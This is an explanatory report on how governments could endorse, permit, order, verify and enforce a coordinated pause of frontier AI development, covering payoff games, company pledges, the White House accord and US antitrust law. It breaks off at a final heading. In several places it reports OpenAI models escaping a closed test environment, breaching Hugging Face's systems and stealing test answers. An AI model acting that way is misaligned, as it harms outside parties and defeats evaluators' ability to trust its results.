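# Government roles in a coordinated pause of AI development

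## What a coordinated pause is and why governments were asked to help

In a coordinated pause of AI development, several competing developers stop specified work at the same time, either for a set period or until a set condition is met. The work is usually the training of new and more capable models, though some proposals also cover the research behind them. The leading developers have never carried out such a pause. But in 2026, the heads of the largest American AI companies and more than a thousand of their employees asked governments to help slow AI development, or at least to help build the means of slowing it. The role of governments in a pause then became a practical question of law, inspection and diplomacy.

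The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). A model is a program that gains its abilities through training, in which computers adjust a very large set of internal numbers until the program does well on example data and practice tasks. Training takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips, most of which are in large data centres. Running a finished model, called inference, also takes compute.

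Much of the present urgency comes from how the companies use their own models internally. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. In its full form, a system would design and develop its successor without human help. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reported that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also has each new model try to make the training code of a small AI model run faster. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People still chose which questions to work on, and Favaro and Clark wrote that full recursive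 self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. They worry that if it does arrive, progress will depend only on the supply of compute, while testing, security and law move no faster than before.

### Pacing, delays and release bans

People use the word "pause" loosely for several measures that stop less, or bind fewer companies, than a coordinated pause does.

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development altogether. One example is a compulsory waiting period before a new model is allowed to help build the next one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI progress under pacing would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", as Huamani and Chan reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Most of what the companies asked for in 2026 was pacing, so readers who treat every request as a call to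 stop will misjudge how governments should respond.

A company can also delay its own work. OpenAI interrupted its model training after a security incident in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In November, Anthropic disclosed a training delay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Neither step obliged any rival to do anything. Anthropic had delayed one pretraining run (the first and longest stage of training) by six weeks while its research continued. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days, and thought the true figure was slightly higher. The estimate comes from a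 model that rests on many assumptions, but the gap between six weeks and three days shows how much the effect of a pause depends on which activity stops.

A ban on releasing AI models still allows companies to develop them internally. The United States tried something close to such a ban in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI responded to officials' concerns by postponing the general launch of GPT-5.6 and offering limited access in tiers. Such restrictions keep a model from customers, but they do not stop its developer from training the next one or using the withheld one in its own lab. Unreleased models can also cause harm. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment,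 reached the internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a ban on releases would not have applied to it.

### Why no company wants to stop alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or race. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher payoff is better for that company.

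| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the AI companies. Exchanging promises does not solve the problem, because a company that fully believes its rival's promise to pause still gains by breaking its own.

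A government penalty can make pausing the better choice. If a government takes an amount *f* from any company that races, racing yields 4 − *f* against a rival that pauses, which is worse than pausing when *f* is above 1. Against a rival that races, it yields 2 − *f*, which is worse than pausing when *f* is above 2. A penalty above 2 therefore makes pausing each company's best choice whatever the other does, while a penalty between 1 and 2 does so only if the company expects the other to pause too. The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the penalty, since a penalty of 5 with a 50% chance of escape deters no better than a certain penalty of 2.5.

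The table simplifies by showing a single choice. Real companies face the choice repeatedly, which can make a pause easier. Suppose each company pauses until it sees the other race, then races in every later round. Suppose also that each values a payoff one round later at a fraction *d* of the same payoff today. Pausing forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Racing at once is worth 4 now and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Pausing is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more, so two patient rivals could sustain a pause without government. But this works only if each company can see what the other is doing, and Anthropic concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The later rounds must also resemble the first. With recursive self-improvement they may not, since a company that cheats once could gain a lead that its rivals never close.

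The table also leaves out reputation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds that careful companies win recruits and that their competitors then copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he described asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had decided their choice. If he is right, the value of restraint is somewhat higher than the 0 in the table. Any such benefit was not enough to keep Anthropic to its own promise to pause, which the company gave up in February 2026.

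The game also leaves out a shared catastrophe, and including one changes it more. Suppose that any racing, by one company or both, carries an expected loss *L* that falls on everyone. Racing against a pausing rival then yields 4 − *L*, so once *L* is above 1, a company would rather join a pause than cheat on it. Against a racing rival, however, racing yields 2 − *L* and pausing yields 0 − *L*. Racing is therefore better however large *L* becomes, because the company that stops suffers the disaster anyway. (If a second racer increases the danger, stopping alone reduces the expected loss, which weakens the case for racing.) This is an assurance game, in which both pausing and both racing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Anthropic's stated position fits this version better than the prisoner's dilemma, since the company expects that it would pause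 if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so.

The companies' incentives affect what a government has to supply. If each company would rather pause as long as the others do (an assurance game), reliable evidence that the others have stopped may be enough. If each would rather continue even when the others stop (a prisoner's dilemma), that evidence is useless without a penalty for continuing. Outsiders cannot see a company's true payoffs, and a company that meant to cheat would still say it was willing to pause, so a cautious designer plans for both evidence and penalties.

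There are also more than two players. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quoted a paper by Amanda Askell and others that called the erosion of safety under competition a collective action problem, in which everybody would gain from cooperating but each believes it would do better by defecting. Felstead, a lawyer who works on competition policy, added that each laboratory may think itself more careful than the rest and conclude that it ought to keep going. With five or ten developers, a single holdout can spoil the arrangement, and that holdout may be in another country. The table also leaves out the public, which would bear most of the harm from an accident.

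### How the request reached governments

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter whose signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be verifiable, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the signatories did not explain how verification would work. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead attributes this to the assurance problem, meaning that no laboratory could be confident the others would pause too.

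One company, Anthropic, did for a time promise to pause on its own. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. It committed the company to pause if "our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures" (quoted in PC Gamer). Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's stated reason followed the logic of the payoff table. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). One may doubt the motive, since the change also suited the company commercially. The case is still useful evidence about voluntary pauses, because the promise lapsed before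 it had been publicly tested.

A little over three months later, Anthropic returned to the subject in *When AI builds itself*, this time asking for a pause that would bind everyone. Several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. The terms would have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Favaro and Clark cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as proof that rivals can verify each other's compliance, but acknowledged that such regimes took decades to build. They wrote that one laboratory could pause at once, but that this would do little more than change which company was in front.

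The Hugging Face breach became public on 21 July 2026. A week later, employees of the frontier companies issued the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,171 signatories. They include Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials.

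The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and they named no agency, threshold or date. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later, backed by a third party. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the US government.

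On 12 September Amodei turned the general request into a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for a change of mind: the growing part that AI plays in building AI, and the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents had misbehaved in ways that a more capable group could have made catastrophic. In 2023, by contrast, Amodei had seen little sense in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. The plan has three steps, and each contains something for a government to do:

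1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support, since competition law is hostile to rivals who agree to hold back their products.
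3. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's, as far as they can verify compliance.

The industry's other leaders responded within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of them accepted a date or a limit that day. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily and said that a refusal would expose the plan as a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interests. Altman did say that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. But Sacks's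 challenge does not address the companies' main argument, which is that a firm slowing down alone loses its place to a less careful one. The challenge has more force against the parts of the plan that put a company at little competitive disadvantage, such as letting evaluators in.

Amodei wrote in the September essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. The company said in June that it would expect to pause if others verifiably did. That statement is compatible with Amodei's November position only if one reads it as conditional on verification systems that nobody has yet built.

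Others do want a stop. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a mandatory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if that failed and China raced on, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. Much of Lifland's disagreement with Amodei is about how much time is needed. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland expects the work to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown confined to the United States and its allies would end before the problem was solved.

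A government can help with a pause in six ways, and it may take on one without the rest. It can endorse a pause, which lends public support but creates no legal duty. The White House has used this kind of influence in an accord that, by Amodei's account, advocated steps like embedded evaluators across the industry. A government can also permit a pause by exempting a specified agreement between competitors from antitrust law. It can order one by statute, regulation or executive action, in which case the companies need no agreement among themselves. It can verify compliance by gathering evidence that does not depend on a developer's word, and it can punish breaches so that developers don't gain by racing while others pause. Finally, it can negotiate with other countries, since the remaining developers are abroad, where no single government can give orders.

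## Endorsing a pause without legal force

The United States has not endorsed a pause of AI development, but on 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety promises without legal force. The accord is a recent example of a government relying on endorsement alone, though it includes no request to pause.

An endorsement does not penalize a company that races, but it can still change the outcome. In an assurance game, a public promise by all the companies gives each a reason to expect the others to stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, the promise helps only if breaking it harms the company, for instance because recruits or customers leave. Like a fine, this loss of reputation depends on somebody noticing the breach.

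### What an endorsement can add

A government can bring rival companies together. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies in August 2026, and that the meeting produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. Attendance alone is little evidence that such a meeting worked. It has worked if the companies leave with a joint decision that they had not reached separately and that includes the most reluctant company. A lasting organisation is better evidence. *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, after the White House announced an earlier set of promises in 2023. The four companies might have created it without the White House's involvement.

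An endorsement can also set a common standard for a pause, with one definition of the work that stops and one way to measure it. The standard is good enough if two outsiders can apply it to the same company and reach the same answer. A framework that the government keeps private, as it did in August, fails this test because outsiders cannot apply it.

Executives may also need a way to justify a pause to investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An executive who gives up revenue because of those risks has to answer to people who bought shares because of that possible valuation, and this is easier if the president asked for the delay. If a company announces a costly delay, cites the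 government's request and keeps the support of its board and funders, that would be a sign that the endorsement worked. The request would not protect the company from competition law, however.

A signed promise gives the public a named person to hold to account. That works if outsiders can tell whether the company kept the promise, and if a company that breaks it loses something, such as a government contract or its chief executive.

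### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

About two weeks before the signing, Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. The administration prizes American dominance in AI, which Trump increasingly treats as central to his legacy, according to Basu. On the day of the signing, Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. He also doubted that outsiders could inspect frontier models, telling reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". He said existing agencies such as the FBI would catch people who misused the models, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. His doubt about inspection fits poorly with the accord, which asks companies to let outside auditors assess their controls.

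China's public response also gave the administration an argument against slowing down. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused American organisations of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow its own development, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

The accord goes by two names and can be mistaken for two agreements. Some reports, including TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. TechSpot and Basu, who uses the name "Accord", both link to the same post on Trump's Truth Social account, and the six companies, the date and the four-part structure also match. The Joint Commitment that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, discussed in October is therefore almost certainly the same document. "Super intelligence"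 in the accord's title is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, whereas researchers usually use the word for systems that far exceed human ability.

The document has one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the 2023 commitments.

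Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits. In December the companies agreed on dates for these layers. The table lists the dates alongside Mascellino's account of the layers.

| Layer | What the company should do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
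| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems found | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the control teams and auditors, and make sure that problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

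Nothing in these terms slows development. They set no limit on training compute, no waiting period between models and no level of capability at which work must stop. A company could adopt all four layers and still train its next model on schedule. The commitment to fix problems comes closest to slowing development, since repairs take time, but a company may keep training while it makes them. The external auditor also falls short of the embedded evaluator that Amodei had proposed, unless a company chooses to grant continuing, employee-like access. According to TechSpot, companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

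Trump called the accord "morally binding", a phrase with no settled legal meaning. In practice, the signatories have given their word in public, and the text sets no consequence for breaking it. Safety advocates pointed out that this is different from being enforceable, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported. An indirect legal route exists through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, which can act against companies that deceive the public and so could bring a case against one that falsely advertised its compliance. But Duball noted that Trump did not include the FTC in his list of agencies that would deal with bad actors.

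#### From signature to deadlines

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is among its leaders. Its work includes reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" on AI, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Companies will consider those divisions when deciding how much weight to give an endorsement, because a promise to one faction may be worth little if another prevails.

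The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system through which companies warn the government early of breaches and hacks. Its leaders warned companies that they would not accept late reports, weak fixes or attempts to avoid responsibility, but they named no penalty. The meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

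On 3 December the task force met the six signatories and obtained the dates in the table. These dates improve on the September text, because a journalist can ask each company on 1 January for the name of its auditor. But the pledges remain voluntary, and nobody has set a date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The commitment on board oversight is weaker still, because the companies only "will aim to" have a committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

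Of the tests above, the accord has done best at convening. Musk, Zuckerberg and Amodei agreed to the same text, and a second meeting with dates followed. The accord has not yet produced a common standard, since the standards due in January are internal and may differ between companies. Whether it gives companies cover with investors is untested, because none of its commitments would cost a company much revenue. On accountability, outsiders will be able to see whether a company hired an auditor but not necessarily what the auditor found.

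#### Supporters and critics

Supporters agree that the accord is useful but disagree about what should follow it. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, treated the matter as settled and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", and Zuckerberg also described it as a beginning. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for Cato, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step, but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Self-regulation has some merit because companies know their own systems best and can change an internal control faster than Congress can change a statute.

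Critics doubt that the companies will act on what they know. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, the company already had the information, and another internal team would not have helped unless someone could overrule the executives. The board committee is supposed to do that, but its members also have duties to shareholders. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" would reduce the harm. The last of these is the most relevant to a pause, because the accord leaves every company with the same reasons to race that it had before signing.

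### The record of earlier promises

The Biden administration tried the same approach in July 2023, when it announced voluntary commitments by seven companies. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, invest in cybersecurity, develop ways of marking AI-generated content and report publicly on their systems' abilities and limits. The promises covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market. The companies intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). A second group of companies accepted similar terms that September, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) contains the same clause. Congress has passed no such law for frontier models, and the commitments, though meant to be temporary, became the main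 federal policy.

Observers immediately saw that most of the points were so vague that both sides could declare success "without doing much that they don't already do", in the words of *ChatGPT Performance Drifts, Apple Grapples With Generative AI*, from the newsletter The Batch. Tim Fist of the think tank CNAS (2023) warned that there is a big difference, especially in security, between doing something on paper and doing it well enough to reduce the main risks.

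Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) later measured compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and used it to score the public disclosures of the 16 companies that had joined by then. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the internal numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Their average on this was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

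These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company may have scored zero because it published nothing, not because its security is poor. A company with excellent defences has some reason not to describe them. But the public cannot hold a company to a promise if it cannot tell non-disclosure from failure, so the study recommended that companies publish verifiable evidence of how they meet their commitments. The accord does not appear to require that the auditors' findings be published.

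The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, came much closer to a pause. Each company agreed to publish a framework defining when a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. In effect, each company promised to pause by itself, and the governments at the summit endorsed these promises. But each company chose its own threshold, and no outside body decided whether a company had crossed it. Several companies had not published a framework by the deadline, a summit in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic had published one, but it gave up its pledge to pause a year later.

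Endorsement would probably work less well for a pause than its record suggests. Many of the 2023 promises described work that companies were already doing or could easily do, and public evidence of compliance was still patchy. A pause would require a far greater sacrifice. A government that wants to endorse one should at least ask for acts that outsiders can confirm, such as stopping a named training run on a stated date, and publish each company's answer.

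### Who can endorse a pause on the public's behalf

The weight of an endorsement depends partly on who gives it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that choices about governing frontier AI should be made through democratic processes. That principle rules out leaving the decision about a pause to company executives or to the 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, but it does not settle which public body should decide.

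A president can act fastest. The executive branch also has classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear defence that, as OpenAI notes, no private company can replicate. An elected president has a fair claim to speak for the country, whether refusing a slowdown, as Trump has, or endorsing one. But one president can undo the work of another. President Biden followed the 2023 commitments with an executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Companies are unlikely to give up years of work for a policy that may end with the next election.

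A legislature can endorse a pause by passing a resolution, which creates no legal duty. Legislatures debate in public and include the opposition, so their support is harder to dismiss as one leader's preference, but they are slow. Duball reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said technological advances and "elusive" consensus had "rendered obsolete" the principles drawn up by a House task force on AI. The bills now before Congress would go further and create binding powers.

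Only an international body can address developers in several countries at once. But its authority comes from governments, some of them unelected, and its declarations change with their politics. The declaration from the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety. The New Delhi Declaration of 2026 stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", and MeriTalk reported that this framing matches the Trump administration's positions. An international endorsement of a pause would therefore depend on leading governments changing their views.

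A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence and then make recommendations. Its members don't need campaign money, and they can spend weekends on a question that most voters consider for a few minutes. But they are unelected and can't be voted out. Ireland dealt with this problem by having its assembly advise and its voters decide. In 2017 the assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament then put the question to a referendum, and the public voted in 2018. An assembly on AI could similarly work out acceptable terms for a pause and leave a legislature to authorise it.

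#### What polls can and cannot show

Polls have found broad support for caution, though their questions differ. In April 2023, YouGov told more than 20,000 American adults about the open letter calling for a pause and its signatories' fears, then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. About 69% said yes. The question left out opponents' arguments, which probably raised the figure.

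In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development went more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question is a more demanding test of support because it states the trade-off, but people can want safety rules without wanting a pause.

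The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want proof of safety and control first with people who want a permanent ban, and the institute campaigns on the subject. All three polls predate the Hugging Face breach and the companies' own requests for help, so opinion may have shifted since.

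Even a large, recent majority in a poll would not authorise a pause. Respondents who favour one have not said which companies should stop, for how long, or what the country should do if China continues, and they cannot be held responsible for the result. Only a body that can settle those terms and must answer for them afterwards can authorise a pause. Polls can help such a body judge whether it has enough public support to act. They can also show when a government's position differs from the public's, as Trump's may on slowing AI development, and voters can then decide whether to punish the government for it.

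## Making an agreement between competing companies lawful

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. A coordinated pause looks much like such an agreement, and a president's encouragement would not make it legal. In the 1930s, major oil companies jointly bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known of the programme and approved it. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) because Congress had set a procedure for granting immunity and the companies had not followed it. A government that wants competitors to pause together therefore has to change their legal position.

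### Why a pause resembles a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover almost any business contract, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, examining the market and weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, which means that once a plaintiff proves the agreement existed, the court does not consider the companies' reasons for it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output usually fall into this group.

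A pause is at serious risk of *per se* treatment because the companies would be promising each other to hold back products. They might reply that training a model is research, and that pausing research restricts no output. But in 1969 the Justice Department sued the American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, an arrangement the industry had presented as cooperation for cleaner air. The carmakers settled without a trial, so the case set no precedent, but it shows that enforcers will treat a joint slowdown in research as an antitrust offence.

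The leading case on output limits is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which governs American college sport, had restricted the number of football games that colleges could sell to television. The Supreme Court wrote that price-fixing and output limits "are ordinarily condemned" without further inquiry. It made an exception for the NCAA because competing teams cannot offer a sport unless they agree on its rules, such as the size of the field, but it still struck down the television plan under the rule of reason. AI developers can hardly use the same exception, since they bring models to market without any agreement among themselves. They would do better to rely on another point in the case, that courts may hesitate to condemn unfamiliar types of arrangement. No court has yet ruled on a pause that begins when a model fails a safety test.

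Even under the rule of reason, a company could not defend the pause just by arguing that it made people safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ethical code's ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so judges could not hear evidence that it was too dangerous in one industry. The Court added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute, and that industries wanting special treatment should ask Congress.

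The case makes a safety defence hard because the companies' best argument for a pause is that competition itself creates the danger. They could try to argue that a pause would benefit competition. For example, if customers refuse to buy AI agents that break into other people's systems, a pause that fixes the problem might improve the product and enlarge the market. But much of the argument for a pause concerns harm to people who buy nothing from the companies, which is the hardest part to fit into the rule of reason. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI differs in kind from engineering because its risks are catastrophic and widely spread. A court might accept that argument, but no company could count on it when signing an agreement.

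The financial risk is large because many parties can sue. The Justice Department can bring civil cases and prosecutions under the Sherman Act, and the FTC can bring civil cases over the same conduct under the FTC Act. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents, and private plaintiffs, who bring most antitrust cases, can recover three times their losses. Suppose 10 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a pause made the service worth 5% less than it would otherwise have been. The loss is $1 per subscriber per month, or $120 million a year, and trebling raises it to $360 million. Each defendant can be liable for the whole amount. In the payoff table used earlier, a joint pause was worth 3 to each company and a joint race 2, so an expected legal cost above 1 would make racing better for both, even if they trusted each other completely.

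### Four versions of a coordinated pause

How much legal risk the companies run depends on how they arrange the pause. In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which tests for dangerous capabilities trigger a pause:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, stops work on similar models and withholds related research.
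3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. Researchers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organise this, and Felstead assessed the antitrust exposure of each.

**Voluntary pausing** means that each company decides for itself, under public pressure but without any commitment. This carries little legal risk, because Section 1 applies only where there is an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that rivals do not conspire merely by behaving alike. Public signalling can still create legal risk. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, after its chief executive used a public call with analysts to tell its only rival the terms on which a price war could end. The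 FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. A company that announces it will pause if named competitors do the same could raise the same concern.

In a pausing agreement, the companies sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to notify each other of failures and to stop specified work. This version carries the greatest legal risk because competitors promise in the contract itself to limit research and supply.

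**A shared auditor.** Each company signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure, whether in its own model or in a competitor's. Having no contract with one another helps the companies somewhat, but courts can still infer an agreement among companies that deal with the same intermediary if each joined because it knew the others would. A federal appeals court did so in 2015, when it upheld a ruling that Apple had organised a conspiracy among book publishers through separate e-book contracts. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests, with no discretion over the result, would at least give the companies an arguable case for being judged under the rule of reason.

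A government can require the pause by statute or regulation. Companies that stop because the law requires it have not conspired, so this approach raises no antitrust problem.

The arrangements that make a pause more likely to hold also make it easier to prosecute. These include a commitment by the companies, mandatory reporting of failures, inspections and penalties for cheating. Each leaves documents that a plaintiff could use to prove the agreement and its terms, as Felstead points out. The companies could weaken the evidence by keeping the arrangement vague, but then they would lose the assurance they needed. They cannot resolve this conflict by designing the agreement differently, which is the strongest reason to involve the government even when the companies say they want the agreement.

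Inspection adds a smaller legal risk, because companies that see each other's unreleased models may learn launch dates or product plans, and courts can treat such exchanges as a way of reducing competition. A government can reduce this risk by having the evaluators report only whether each company has kept to the terms.

OpenAI's charter has long committed it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead argues that OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but would probably need the other project's consent to assist it. The two companies might then have an agreement that restricts output.

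### The subscribers' lawsuit

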